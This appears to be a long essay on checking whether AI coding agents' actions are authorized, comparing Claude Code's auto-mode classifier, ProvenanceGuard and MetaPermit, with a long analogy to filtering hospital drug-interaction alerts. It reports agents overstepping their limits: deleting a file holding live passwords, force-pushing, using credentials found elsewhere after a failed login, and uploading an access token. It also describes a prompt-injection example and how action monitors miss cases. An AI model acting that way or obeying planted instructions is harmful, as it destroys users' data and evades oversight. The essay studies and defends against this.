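Asking whether an action fits the task combines three questions: whether the action relates to the task, whether the task needs it, and whether the operator authorized it. The answers differ in many of the most important cases.

| Operator's request | Agent's action | Related? | Needed? | Authorized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
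| "Clean up old branches" | List the branches | Yes | Yes | Yes, by implication |
| "Clean up old branches" | Delete every branch on the server that matches a pattern | Yes | Only if the operator meant the server's copies | No |
| "Cancel my job" | Cancel the job with the most similar name | Yes | Only if it is the right job | Only if it is the operator's job |
| Release a new version | Use a password found in another file after the login fails | Yes | Possibly | No |

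All four actions relate to the request, so a gate that checked only for relevance would allow them all. Checking for need is stricter, but overeager actions often pass both tests, because an agent can need something that nobody has given it permission to use, such as the password in the last row.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this problem in *Overeager Coding Agents*. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are obvious rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth, named ".env.old", looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents in the example deleted it. Deleting the file was related to tidying up, but the task didn't require it and the user hadn't authorized it.

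A check for harmful content cannot show whether an action is authorized either. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 scenarios in which the operation stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, an employee may be allowed to issue a refund until a manager withdraws that authority. Each scenario has two permitted versions and two forbidden ones, so a gate that always allows or always blocks gets half of the versions wrong.

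Jing and colleagues tested eight automated reviewers on 160 of these cases. One, a model that screens for unsafe content, allowed all 80 permitted operations but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Two others, Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning switched on and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged every case correctly. Current models can therefore apply permissions accurately if someone has written down who may do what, but operators' requests to agents are rarely that explicit.

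### How auto mode reads authorization

According to Anthropic, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode checks an action against the block rules, then the exceptions, and then what the user has asked for. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorize a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction.

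The classifier also has to judge what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier evaluates the contents of the script. If the agent joins several commands, the classifier treats the whole chain as one action.

Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before passing the session to the classifier, so the agent can't argue that its action is allowed, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the step earlier. In Anthropic's tests, including these messages and the results of tool calls made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. A version given only the agent's commands, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

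In auto mode, the block rules can identify a dangerous action without the stated task. The classifier mainly uses the task to decide whether to lift a block, so misreading the task tends to let a dangerous action through.

In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real overeager actions, and the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a loose remark as consent. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier counted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic reworded the classifier's instructions to try to correct the problem but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

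Delegation between agents can also obscure what the user authorized. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally appear, so a step the first agent invented looks like the user's request. Auto mode therefore runs its classifier when the first agent hands over the work, while the user's original words are still available for comparison.

### Tracing each part of an action to its source

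*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, which is meant to make the comparison more systematic. It is based on the principle that every part of a justified action should have a traceable source in the user's request or in what the agent has since found out. ProvenanceGuard ignores tools that only read information, checks the rest in three stages, and blocks an action as soon as it fails one.

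1. **The tool.** A model checks whether the tool's documented function serves the step that the agent is working on. If the user asked to request $30 from Daniel and the agent selects a tool that sends money, the action fails.
2. **The inputs.** A model looks for evidence behind each input that should come from the context. An amount of $300 fails if the user said $30. The match need not be literal, so $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt.
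3. **The interpretation.** A model receives the context without the proposed action and considers whether more than one action would fit. If a user says "handle it" about an overdue fine, the agent could pay, contest the fine or ask what the user wants. Because several actions fit, ProvenanceGuard blocks the payment.

Hiding the proposed action from the model in the last stage prevents it from justifying what the agent already chose. This stage is also the one that would probably catch both of Anthropic's examples. A tool for deleting branches suits a cleanup, and the branch names come from a real listing, but "old branches" could mean branches on the user's machine or on the server. If two jobs have names close to the user's description, either could be "my job".

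She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a single prompt that asks a model whether the action is misaligned. They ran both methods with 11 models on recorded sessions from two benchmarks. From Agent-SafetyBench, they used cases where the user had left out necessary information. The other benchmark, WorkBench, consists of office tasks with a known correct sequence of actions.

| Average across 11 models | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
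|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench: misaligned sessions missed (148 sessions) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Agent-SafetyBench: aligned sessions interrupted (34 sessions) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| WorkBench: misaligned sessions missed (62 sessions) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| WorkBench: successful sessions interrupted (326 sessions) | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The improvement is largest where the request was incomplete, the problem the interpretation stage addresses. On WorkBench, the improvement depended on the model. GPT-5 missed 2.3% of misaligned sessions with the single prompt and 7.4% with ProvenanceGuard, a difference that chance could explain, but several weaker models improved greatly. The extra stages also raised the average cost per case from $0.003 to $0.011.

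The main obstacle to using ProvenanceGuard is how often it interrupts. Agent-SafetyBench had only 34 aligned sessions, so the increase from 10.9% to 14.5% could be due to chance, but either rate is high. In that benchmark, 81% of the sessions were misaligned. If only 1% were, which might be closer to everyday work, about 6% of ProvenanceGuard's flags would be correct at the same error rates.

It also relies on the agent's plan to decide which step the action should serve. If the plan departs from the request, an action that follows the plan can pass. Auto mode avoids this by withholding everything the agent writes about its reasons from the classifier. But it also withholds the results of tool calls. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether that name came from the cluster or the agent made it up, whereas ProvenanceGuard can trace where the name came from.

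### Grading the action and applying fixed rules

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, divide the work differently. A language model describes each proposed action by choosing values for five attributes, and a fixed list of rules turns the description into a decision. Three of the attributes are whether the user wants an action at all, how clear the request is (clear, ambiguous or incomprehensible) and whether the risk is high or low. The fourth is whether the inputs agree with the request. The fifth grades how the tool relates to the user's goal:

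- **Direct:** it does the main thing the user asked for.
- **Prerequisite:** it is necessary for a direct step.
- **Supporting:** it would help, but the agent can finish without it.
- **Misaligned:** it has nothing to do with the goal.

The software then goes through the rules in order and applies the first that matches:

1. Deny if the user did not ask for an action.
2. Deny if the request is incomprehensible.
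3. Deny if the tool is misaligned.
4. Deny if the inputs are misaligned.
5. Deny if the request is ambiguous and the risk is high.
6. Deny if the tool is only supporting and the risk is high.
7. Allow if the risk is low.
8. Allow if the request is clear and the tool is direct or a prerequisite.
9. Deny everything else.

Suppose Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob. While reading her transactions, the agent finds a note in which an attacker, Eve, tells it to send her the money instead. The payment tool is direct, because Alice asked for a payment. But the recipient doesn't match her request, so rule 4 denies the transfer to Eve. The agent then proposes paying Bob, and rule 8 allows it.

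The branch deletion would probably fail at rule 5, since the request is ambiguous and the risk is high. Cancelling the job with the closest name would probably fail there too. The rules make these decisions easy to inspect, and an owner can change a rule without rewriting the model's instructions.

However, MetaPermit has no separate test for authorization. If an agent's login fails and it finds another password, using that password may count as a prerequisite for a clearly stated goal. Rule 8 would then allow it, provided the model accepts the password as a reasonable input. MetaPermit instructs the model to reject values found in outside content if the request doesn't need them, so a password that the request does need could be accepted. An owner who worries about overeager actions would have to add an attribute for whether the user has granted access to the resource.

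Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit against prompt injection, using 7,545 attacks for each of two models. With Qwen3-235B, 26.5% of attacks succeeded without a defense and none succeeded with MetaPermit. But MetaPermit also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed from 62.4% to 50.1%. The losses were greatest on open-ended work. On a set of tasks involving the code-sharing site GitHub, completion fell from 69% to 19% with Qwen3-235B and from 54% to 30% with the other model, MiniMax-M2.7. These tests did not measure how often MetaPermit stops an agent that overreaches on its own initiative.

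The fixed rules also made decisions more consistent, but only somewhat. Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 requests 20 times. MetaPermit gave the same verdict all 20 times for 42% of the requests, compared with 32% when the model decided directly. The model chose the same five values every time for only 6%. Fixed rules can give the same verdict despite some of this variation, but they still depend on how a model interprets the request.

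### The objection that requests are too imprecise

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, doubt that a user's request can support this kind of check. A request such as "fix this bug" doesn't specify which files the agent may change or whether it may restart a server. If a gate judges every later action against the request, any vagueness in the request affects every decision. A better model would not solve this, because only the user knows some of the missing information. They consider explicit rules more reliable. Software can unambiguously check a rule that allows reading anything in the project folder, whereas a model has to guess whether reading a system password file is relevant to a bug.

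They also cite industry practice. As of April 2026, they found that none of 21 production systems checked actions against the user's request in this way, while at least 14 used each of three other methods: written policies, approval prompts and configured limits. That argument is weaker now that Claude Code's default is auto mode, which judges actions against the user's messages. Auto mode was already available in April, so they either missed it or used a definition that excluded it.

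The argument about missing information is much stronger, because no classifier can determine whether "old branches" included the ones on the server if the user never said so. A gate can still block dangerous actions that the request doesn't clearly cover, so that vagueness leads to extra blocks and questions instead of damage. Auto mode follows this approach, but it misses some dangerous actions because the classifier wrongly judges that the request covers them.

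Explicit rules have gaps too, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because users can't list in advance every permission an agent will need. Rules are best for limits that stay the same from task to task, such as which folders are private. For everything else, the gate has to rely on the user's request or prompt the user for a decision.

### Asking when the request does not settle the matter

Asking the user can supply the information a model lacks. Wang and colleagues cite research on software tasks in which letting agents ask questions improved success by up to 74%. They propose that software should look for ambiguities before the agent starts, while the user is still thinking about the task. An early answer can also apply to many later actions, whereas a permission prompt usually applies to only one.

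This works only if the system recognizes when a question is necessary. *ClarEval* (2026) tests whether coding agents do. It creates three ambiguous versions of each of 750 clear programming problems, for example by removing the goal or a premise, for a total of 2,250. A missing goal is fairly easy to notice, but "Clean up old branches" looks like a complete instruction, and the agent in Anthropic's incident didn't ask what it meant. ProvenanceGuard's interpretation stage is more promising for such instructions because it searches for a second reading even when the first seems natural.

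Qu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that stopping to ask reduces overreach. With OpenHands, an agent framework that asks before continuing, 0.2% to 4.5% of runs were overeager, depending on the model. With Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which the researchers ran with permissive settings, the rates were between 5.4% and 27.7%. But the benchmark scores overreach separately from task completion, so an agent that stops early will look safe.

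The number of questions has to stay small as well. If a gate interrupted 14.5% of harmless tasks, an operator who set 100 short tasks a day would receive 14 or 15 unnecessary questions. That would use up most of the 18 requests the operator could read carefully in ten minutes.

Operators also have to think before they answer, and in several of the experiments on permission prompts they approved most of the bad requests. A question that offers a choice may work better than a request for approval, because a person can't answer it by clicking "yes" out of habit. An agent could ask, for example, "Should I delete only the branches on your machine, or also those on the server?" None of those experiments compared the two forms, so this is a guess, but an owner could test it by planting ambiguous tasks whose correct reading is known.

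Asking is therefore a good answer to the objection when the gate can identify a specific ambiguity with serious consequences. If the request is vague throughout, asking works poorly because the operator would have to specify the whole task one question at a time, which takes more effort than rewriting the request.

### Writing a task statement that a gate can use

Stating the limits of a task clearly can greatly change what the agent does in the first place. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on pairs of scenarios identical except for a passage stating what the user had authorized. None of the runs with the passage were overeager, compared with 17.1% of the runs without it. Removing the passage also raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every model they compared across frameworks.

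The reported significance level suggests that the Claude Code result rests on only about a dozen scenarios that changed. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) interprets the result as a sign that the agent matches its actions to the stated limits and doesn't infer limits from the task. That is worrying for anyone who leaves the limits unstated, and a good reason to write them down. Written limits also give the gate something definite to compare each action with.

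An operator can write a usable statement in six steps:

1. **Name the result and the exact target.** Give the job's number, the folder or the server. "My job" and "the old ones" leave the agent to choose.
2. **Say where the task ends.** Mention nearby things that the agent might reasonably include, such as copies on a server or other people's files.
3. **Name any dangerous step you want.** If the work requires a force-push, say so and say to which branch. Write it as an instruction, since a gate may not treat "can we fix this?" as permission.
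4. **Say what to do about obstacles.** Many overeager actions begin with a failed login or a failed check. "If the login fails, stop and tell me" rules out a search for other passwords.
5. **Say how long a permission lasts.** An approval for today's release shouldn't cover next week's. If you change your mind, withdraw the permission in words.
6. **Look for a second reading.** Imagine a stranger carrying out the request. If they could reasonably do two different things, and one would be hard to undo, add the missing detail.

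"Clean up old branches" might become "Delete the branches on my machine that are already merged into main. Don't delete anything on the server. If a branch has unmerged work, leave it and list it for me." With those instructions, a gate can allow the local deletions and block any deletion on the server. "Cancel my job" might become "Cancel job 48213. If it has already finished, tell me and don't cancel anything else," which removes the need to guess from similar job names.

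Operators don't need this much detail for every task. A request to find a function or correct a spelling mistake can be short, since few of the actions it calls for could do harm. The detail is worth adding when the agent can delete, publish, spend money or change access. Limits that apply to every task belong in standing rules, so the operator writes them only once.

Even a careful task statement can depend on facts it doesn't contain. "Already merged into main" is precise, but a gate can apply that condition only if it can check which branches have been merged.

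## Giving the check the facts it needs

One command in the repository lists the branches already merged into main. A gate needs that list to allow the deletions the operator asked for and block the others. Otherwise, its decisions are guesses, or it treats every deletion the same way.

Most drug interaction alerts have no equivalent of that list. The rule contains only two drug names, so the same alert appears for a patient in danger and for one whose blood tests are normal. Some hospitals have changed their software to check the patient's record before showing an alert. This has removed large numbers of alerts, in one case more than nine in ten, but there is much less evidence about what happened to patients afterwards.

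### How one fact removes false positives

The command "git reset --hard" returns a project's files to their last committed version (stored in version control) and discards later edits. Suppose agents run it 1,000 times, 50 of them in projects with uncommitted work. A gate that recognizes only the command has to flag all 1,000, and 5% of its flags are correct. If the gate also checks for uncommitted work, it flags only the 50, which saves the operator almost nine hours of reading at 33 seconds per request.

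The owner also gains a choice. Blocking all 1,000 resets would stop 950 harmless ones, which is impractical, but blocking 50 may be reasonable.

But the gate can now let through a reset that the cruder rule would have flagged, if the check fails to detect the uncommitted work in one of the 50 cases. Any fact that can suppress a flag carries this risk, so the owner needs to know how often the fact is wrong, especially for actions that could do serious damage.

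### A decision tree for potassium

Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021) replaced simple pair rules with decision trees for eight drug combinations in *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*. Prescribers at an Arizona hospital had overridden the alerts for each combination more than 1,000 times in three months. Each tree is a series of questions about the drugs and the patient that leads to one of three recommendations: avoid the combination; usually avoid it or reduce the risk; or take no special precautions.

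One tree covers potassium supplements taken with a potassium-sparing diuretic, a drug that makes the body lose water but keep potassium. Together they can raise potassium enough to cause a fatal heart rhythm. Besides the two drug names, the tree uses the diuretic dose and the patient's blood potassium level.

The University Hospital Zurich used a similar check for a wider range of drugs that raise potassium. Beeler, Eschmann and colleagues (2019), in *Negligible impact of highly patient-specific decision support for potassium-increasing drug-drug interactions*, describe its branches, with potassium measured in milliequivalents per liter:

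1. **Is the combination serious?** The software considers only the top three of six severity levels in the interaction database. For the others it does nothing.
2. **Is there a current potassium value?** If it is below 4.9, the software shows nothing. From 4.9 it shows a warning, and from 5.5, the level that counts as high potassium, it shows an alert.
3. **If there is no current value, has someone ordered a test?** If so, the software shows nothing. If not, it shows a reminder to monitor potassium.

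The software repeats these checks for as long as the patient takes both drugs, and removes the warning once the reason for it is gone. Suppose a patient starts the combination on Monday with a potassium level of 4.2, and no warning appears. On Wednesday the level is 5.0, and a warning appears. The doctor stops the supplement, and the warning disappears. A pair rule would have interrupted the doctor on Monday, when nothing was wrong, and shown nothing on Wednesday.

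Over a year, patients in the Zurich units that displayed the notices had 2,804 such combinations. The check produced 1,287 notices, less than half as many as a pair rule would have. Potassium reached 5.5 on 62 occasions when the software displayed an alert. Beeler and colleagues calculate that if the drugs caused all 62, alerts at the time of ordering would have had a positive predictive value of only 2.2%.

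Other trees need many more facts. For citalopram, an antidepressant, the danger comes from combining it with other drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram. Chou and colleagues' tree uses the dose of citalopram and the identity of the other drug. It also uses several facts about the patient:

- female sex, or an age of 68 or over
- an electrocardiogram reading above 480 milliseconds
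- potassium below 3.5 (for this combination the danger is a low value)
- treatment with a loop diuretic, another drug that removes water
- a past heart attack, heart failure or sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

### Eight trees and 3,020 alerts

Chou and colleagues first tested every branch of the trees on 93 invented patients. They then used three months of 2016 records from the same hospital, covering 24,599 patients, and focused on stays of at least 24 hours. A pair rule would have produced 3,020 interrupting alerts. The trees classified 1,584 of them (52.4%) as needing no special precautions.

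| Combination | Alerts from a pair rule | No precautions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Citalopram with a drug that lengthens the QT interval | 849 | 849 (100%) |
| Fluconazole (an antifungal) with an opioid | 282 | 282 (100%) |
| Fluconazole with a drug that suppresses the immune system | 350 | 37 (11%) |
| Warfarin with an antidepressant | 468 | 4 (1%) |
| Epinephrine with a beta-blocker | 176 | 0 |
| The other three combinations | 895 | 412 (46%) |

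The first two combinations account for 71% of the alerts removed. For the other six, the trees removed only 24% of alerts. Patient data therefore doesn't reduce alerts for every combination. For warfarin with an antidepressant, it mostly confirmed that the warning was justified.

A result of 100% is also somewhat suspect, because a tree that never produces a warning in three months has the same effect as switching the alert off. The real records therefore could not show whether the tree would catch a dangerous case. The fluconazole and opioid tree depends partly on whether the patient is staying in hospital, but the data did not record the type of visit. The 282 alerts came from long stays, and the tree might classify outpatients differently.

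Most importantly, Chou and colleagues counted alerts and did not measure harm. They took four pharmacists' judgements of which patients needed no precautions and applied them to old records. This test could not show whether any of the patients involved in the 1,584 alerts came to harm, or whether prescribers would have paid more attention to the alerts that remained.

The trees also took a lot of work to make. The pharmacists searched the literature for evidence behind every branch, and often found few studies of what makes an interaction more dangerous. Their colleagues then compiled lists of codes for each drug, disease and laboratory test. Many hospitals couldn't use the trees even now, because they buy their interaction rules from a company and have little or no control over the logic.

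A hospital can start with fewer facts. Chou and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the interaction alerts for statins, which are cholesterol drugs, were inappropriate because the software ignored the dose. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* (Jung, Riedmann and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 223 European physicians on which of 20 kinds of information would help to filter alerts. Only four kinds were chosen by a majority, and the severity of the effect and the patient's clinical condition ranked highest. Few of these physicians had used alerts that took such facts into account, so their answers are only a rough guide.

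### Hospitals that filtered their alerts

*Evaluation of context-specific alerts for potassium-increasing drug-drug interactions* (Muylle, Gentens and colleagues, 2020) describes how a university hospital in Brussels changed its alerts for drug combinations that can raise potassium. Previously, every such alert told the prescriber that the two drugs must not be combined. The new system used the patient's recent potassium level to choose between that alert, advice to monitor potassium, and a notice that physicians did not see. The number of alerts shown to physicians fell by 92.8%.

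The share of alerts that physicians accepted rose from 5.7% to 86.5%, but the definition of acceptance also changed. Under the old system, a physician accepted an alert by not prescribing the combination. Under the new one, measuring potassium counted as accepting a middle-level alert. Physicians may already have been measuring it before the change, so the two percentages are not comparable.

Muylle and colleagues found no significant change in how often patients developed high potassium, and concluded that the filter preserved safety. Their data are too imprecise to support that conclusion. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 6.92, so the odds could have fallen by 83% or risen nearly sevenfold. The study does show that a hospital can hide nine in ten alerts without an obvious disaster.

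St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis changed a much wider range of alerts. *Optimizing Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Using a Multidimensional Approach* (Daniels, Burlison and colleagues, 2019) reports 26 changes, affecting 47% of the hospital's interaction alerts. Some changes removed an alert entirely, and others made it depend on the patient. According to St. Jude's *Customized drug interaction alerts address alert fatigue, protect patients* (2019), about 20% of all alerts over three years concerned potassium, which staff were already measuring regularly. The hospital replaced the potassium alert with one that appears only if an earlier potassium result was high.

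Interrupting alerts fell from 22.9 to 14 per 100 orders, and from 6.5 to 1.2 for attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for patients. Removing alerts has risks, and staff reported two patient safety events related to the changes. Without a count of similar events from before the changes, we can't tell whether care became more or less safe.

Chou and colleagues also credit this project with halving the override rate, from 93.9% to 46.8%. That figure is hard to reconcile with St. Jude's account. If alerts fell by about 40% and the override rate halved, overrides should have fallen by about 70%, but the hospital reports a fall of 40%. The two accounts may cover different periods or groups of staff. The reduction in alerts is the more reliable result.

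Allergy alerts can check an even simpler fact, which is whether the patient has taken the drug since the hospital recorded the allergy. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) analyzed 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at a large hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The prescribed drug was itself on the patient's allergy list in only 9.7% of alerts. The rest concerned a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine.

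In 70% of the alerts, the patient had previously received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts. The lower figure is safer because a patient who received the drug only before the allergy was recorded may have reacted to that dose. Even a later dose doesn't show that the patient tolerated the drug, so a filter would also need evidence of that. Nobody has yet tried this filter on live alerts.

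When the records showed no earlier dose, prescribers still overrode 98.8% of allergy alerts. They either had other reasons to consider the drug safe or were dismissing nearly every allergy alert. Physicians at the hospital said in informal conversations that they often expect a false alert and pick a meaningless reason to get past it.

### Changing when an alert appears or what it says

Software can use a patient's potassium level to decide whether to show an alert, or it can show every alert and include the level in the text. Pharmacy Times' *Prescriber Response to Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in High-Risk Patients* (2013) discusses a randomized trial of the second approach among 1,029 outpatient physicians. All received alerts about drug combinations that raise potassium, and one group's alerts also showed the patient's latest potassium and creatinine, a measure of kidney function.

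Adding laboratory values to the alerts did not make physicians more likely to follow them for higher-risk patients. Among patients who already had high potassium or poor kidney function, physicians followed 15.3% of the alerts with the values and 16.8% of those without, a difference that chance could explain. Among patients at normal risk, they followed 14.6% with the values and 18.6% without. Perhaps normal results reassured the physicians, which would often be reasonable.

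Some of the high-risk patients were in real danger. The researchers reviewed the charts of the ten patients with the highest potassium who received the drugs despite the alert. Four developed dangerously high potassium, and two of them needed hospital treatment. None of the ten with the lowest potassium did. But the trial recorded only whether physicians gave the combination, so it would have missed any who gave it and ordered extra blood tests.

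Adding a fact to an alert's text doesn't change the number of alerts. It can help only if the prescriber reads the alert and works out what the fact means for the patient. If the software instead uses the fact to decide whether to show the alert, prescribers have no alert to read in harmless cases, and the remaining alerts are more often worth reading.

Better text can still improve decisions when people read it. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved far fewer bad requests when the screen showed more context. But they handled only 12 requests each, whereas physicians have often learned over years that most alerts don't matter. A gate's owner should therefore first use facts to remove harmless requests, then show the deciding fact in each one that remains. Chou and colleagues cite an observational study in which prescribers dismissed alerts that lacked such information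 and then searched for it themselves.

The best evidence for selecting alerts is the trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, where limiting alerts to high-risk drug combinations made those combinations 12% less common (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024) moved the units to the new alerts one after another in random order and compared 5,534 patients treated after the change with 4,353 treated before it.

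This software used a single fact, that the patient was in intensive care, and did not examine each patient's potassium or age. An earlier panel, which Chou and colleagues cite, had judged 38% of 148 potential drug interactions irrelevant in intensive care. The unit an order comes from is always available to the software, so this kind of tailoring is easy. But only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so part of the improvement may come from introducing alerts in the other four. The trial's main result is about which drugs patients received, and does not show how many injuries the alerts prevented.

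The Zurich check used each patient's potassium level to select its notices, but it had almost no effect. Beeler and colleagues randomly assigned 29 hospital units to display or hide the notices. Potassium tests were more than 72 hours apart in 4.66% of intervals in the units with notices and 4.06% in the others. High potassium occurred during 1.78% of the combinations with notices and 1.31% of those without, a difference that chance could explain.

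Staff in Zurich were already managing the risk. Even in units without notices, they measured potassium every 23.7 hours on average while a patient took such a combination. When a reminder was due but the software hid it, staff ordered a test in 49% of cases and stopped one of the drugs in 48%. When the reminder was visible, they ordered a test in 52% and stopped one of the drugs in 45%. Staff could also ignore the notices, which appeared as a bar at the top of the record.

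A gate can have the same problem. If an agent already checks for uncommitted work before every reset and saves what it finds, a gate with the same information will rarely prevent a loss, however accurate it is.

### Facts that change the verdict on an agent's action

An agent's command often leaves out the fact that determines how much harm the command could do. The table lists six such facts, most of them from incidents or checks that Anthropic has described.

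| Action | Fact to check | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reset a project's files | Is there uncommitted work? | Someone may edit a file after the check. |
| Push code or open a pull request | Is the destination public, private or trusted? | The owner of a private repository can make it public later. |
| Cancel a job or delete a branch | Who created it? | Several people may share one account. |
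| Send a file to a web address or storage service | Is the destination inside the organization? | The list of internal services may be out of date. |
| Change the structure of a database | Is it a test copy or the live one? | A database with "test" in its name may hold live data. |
| Upload a file | Does it contain a password or access token? | The secret may be in a file with a harmless name. |

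Auto mode now gives its classifier the first two facts. Anthropic added them after outside testers found attacks that the classifier missed. When the testers tested it again, the classifier missed fewer attacks.

By default, auto mode trusts only the current repository, so it may treat an upload to the company's own storage as a leak. The owner can prevent this false positive by adding the storage to the trusted list. But each entry lets an agent send data to more places without being blocked, so listing a specific storage location is safer than listing a whole cloud provider.

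The gate needs information about both a file's contents and its destination, because an internal destination is not safe for every file. In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. A gate that checked only whether the cluster belonged to the company would have allowed the upload. Auto mode's rules now distinguish secrets from other confidential information and specify where the agent may access and share each.

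Knowing who owns a job also resolves only some cases. If the operator says "cancel my job" and the job belongs to a colleague, the gate can block the cancellation without asking anyone. If the operator has five jobs running, ownership does not show which one they meant. Likewise, uncommitted work means that a reset would destroy something, but the operator may have asked for that.

### What auto mode's classifier sees

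An agent has often found many of these facts by the time it proposes an action. It may have listed the jobs, read the repository's settings and explained why the step is safe. The simplest way to inform the gate would be to pass it all of this, but auto mode gives its classifier only the operator's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls.

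The agent's explanations are unreliable in the cases that matter. An agent that has mistaken a colleague's job for its own will say the job is its own, perhaps persuasively. The classifier never reads the explanations, so an agent also cannot get a harmful action approved simply by hiding its reasons.

Tool results are a risk because they are the main route for prompt injection. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to comply. The classifier isn't given the file, so the text in it can't influence the decision. Its input does include the agent's attempt to send passwords to an outside address, which the operator never requested, and that is enough to block the action. A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to any that look like an attack.

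In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. It blocked requested actions when it received only the tool calls. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and makes the agent's own account less likely to influence the verdict.

These tests support the choice but aren't conclusive. Anthropic has not published the rates for the alternatives, and it describes adding the agent's messages and the tool results together, so the comparison doesn't show whether adding only the tool results would have made the classifier worse.

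Because the classifier doesn't read tool results, it can't distinguish a name the agent found, such as "job abc123", from one it invented. ProvenanceGuard can, but only by reading tool results, which lets an attacker influence the check through text in those results.

A gate can look up some of the missing facts itself. Software outside the agent can query the cluster for the owner of job abc123, or check with the code-hosting service whether a repository is public, and pass only the answer to the classifier. An attacker can't hide instructions in a field that can contain only "public", "private" or "trusted", as they could in a web page. File names leave more room for planted text, so reporting only whether there is uncommitted work is safer than listing the files, though it gives the classifier less information about what a reset would destroy.

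Such a lookup would show that the job exists and who owns it, but not why the agent chose it. That is often enough to prevent serious harm, because the lookup would find no match for an invented name and would show when a job belongs to a colleague. The gate could still let the agent cancel the wrong job among the operator's own, but that is usually a smaller loss.

The source of each fact also matters. Anyone who can edit a repository's description can call the repository private when it is public, so the hosting service's access setting is better evidence. An agent can also change the address behind a familiar label such as "origin", the usual name for a project's main copy on a server, so the gate should check the address itself.

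### When a fact is missing or out of date

Missing values caused most of the notices in Zurich. Reminders that the patient had no current potassium result made up 869 of the 1,287. The check treated a missing result as something for staff to correct, and sent no reminder if someone had already ordered a test.

St. Jude's potassium alert appears only if an earlier result was high, so a patient without a result gets no alert. That is reasonable in a hospital that measures potassium regularly, but in one that doesn't, staff would get no alert for the patients they know least about. The owner of a gate has to decide what it does when a value is unknown as deliberately as when the value is known. Otherwise, the software may treat "the check did not run" the same as "no uncommitted work found".

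A gate can usually check a repository or a job's owner within seconds, whereas a potassium test requires a blood sample and a laboratory. The gate should therefore try to look up a missing fact before it involves the operator. If the lookup fails, it should base its decision on the worst plausible answer. When a gate can't determine whether a repository is public, it should treat a push as publication. When it can't determine who last edited a file but has saved a copy, it can let the agent continue, because the operator can restore the old version.

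If only the operator can supply the fact, the gate should prompt the operator for it. "Is job 48213 yours?" is easier to answer correctly than "Allow this command?", and the operator has to think about the job to answer it. The owner should also log which facts were missing. If the operator has to answer questions about job ownership ten times a day, connecting the gate to the cluster's records will save more of the operator's time than rewording the question.

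Old facts can be as harmful as missing ones, and keeping one important fact up to date can help more than collecting several others at the start. In *Developing strategies for predicting hyperkalemia in potassium-increasing drug-drug interactions*, Eschmann, Beeler and colleagues (2016) compared predictions made when a patient started a combination of these drugs with predictions updated throughout treatment. At the start, a prediction that used several facts about the patient had a positive predictive value of only 3.1%. With continuous monitoring, the current potassium value alone raised it to 8.25%, and additional facts raised it to 9.34%.

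A hospital usually has time to react to rising potassium, because a later test can reveal the rise before it does harm. A deletion takes effect immediately, so the gate's last useful check is the one just before the command runs. An agent might propose a reset in the morning, when the project has no uncommitted work to lose, and a colleague might edit a file before the operator approves the reset after lunch. The gate should repeat the check after the approval and ask the operator again if the result has changed.

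Other facts stay valid longer. A job seldom changes owner, so a gate can look up the owner once and reuse the result for the rest of the session. The list of trusted destinations needs regular review, because a company may give up a web address that a stranger then registers. An owner can set a time limit for each fact, after which the gate treats it as unknown and looks it up again.

Some facts are not recorded in any system. Chou and colleagues wanted their tree for epinephrine and beta-blockers to include a branch for epinephrine used in skin, dental or plastic surgery, but they had to leave it out because the data did not link a drug to the condition it was treating. Similarly, a team may agree in a meeting to release nothing before Monday and never write that down. No lookup will find that decision, so someone has to add it to the gate's rules or tell the agent before it starts.

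## Screening in stages and responding to a flag

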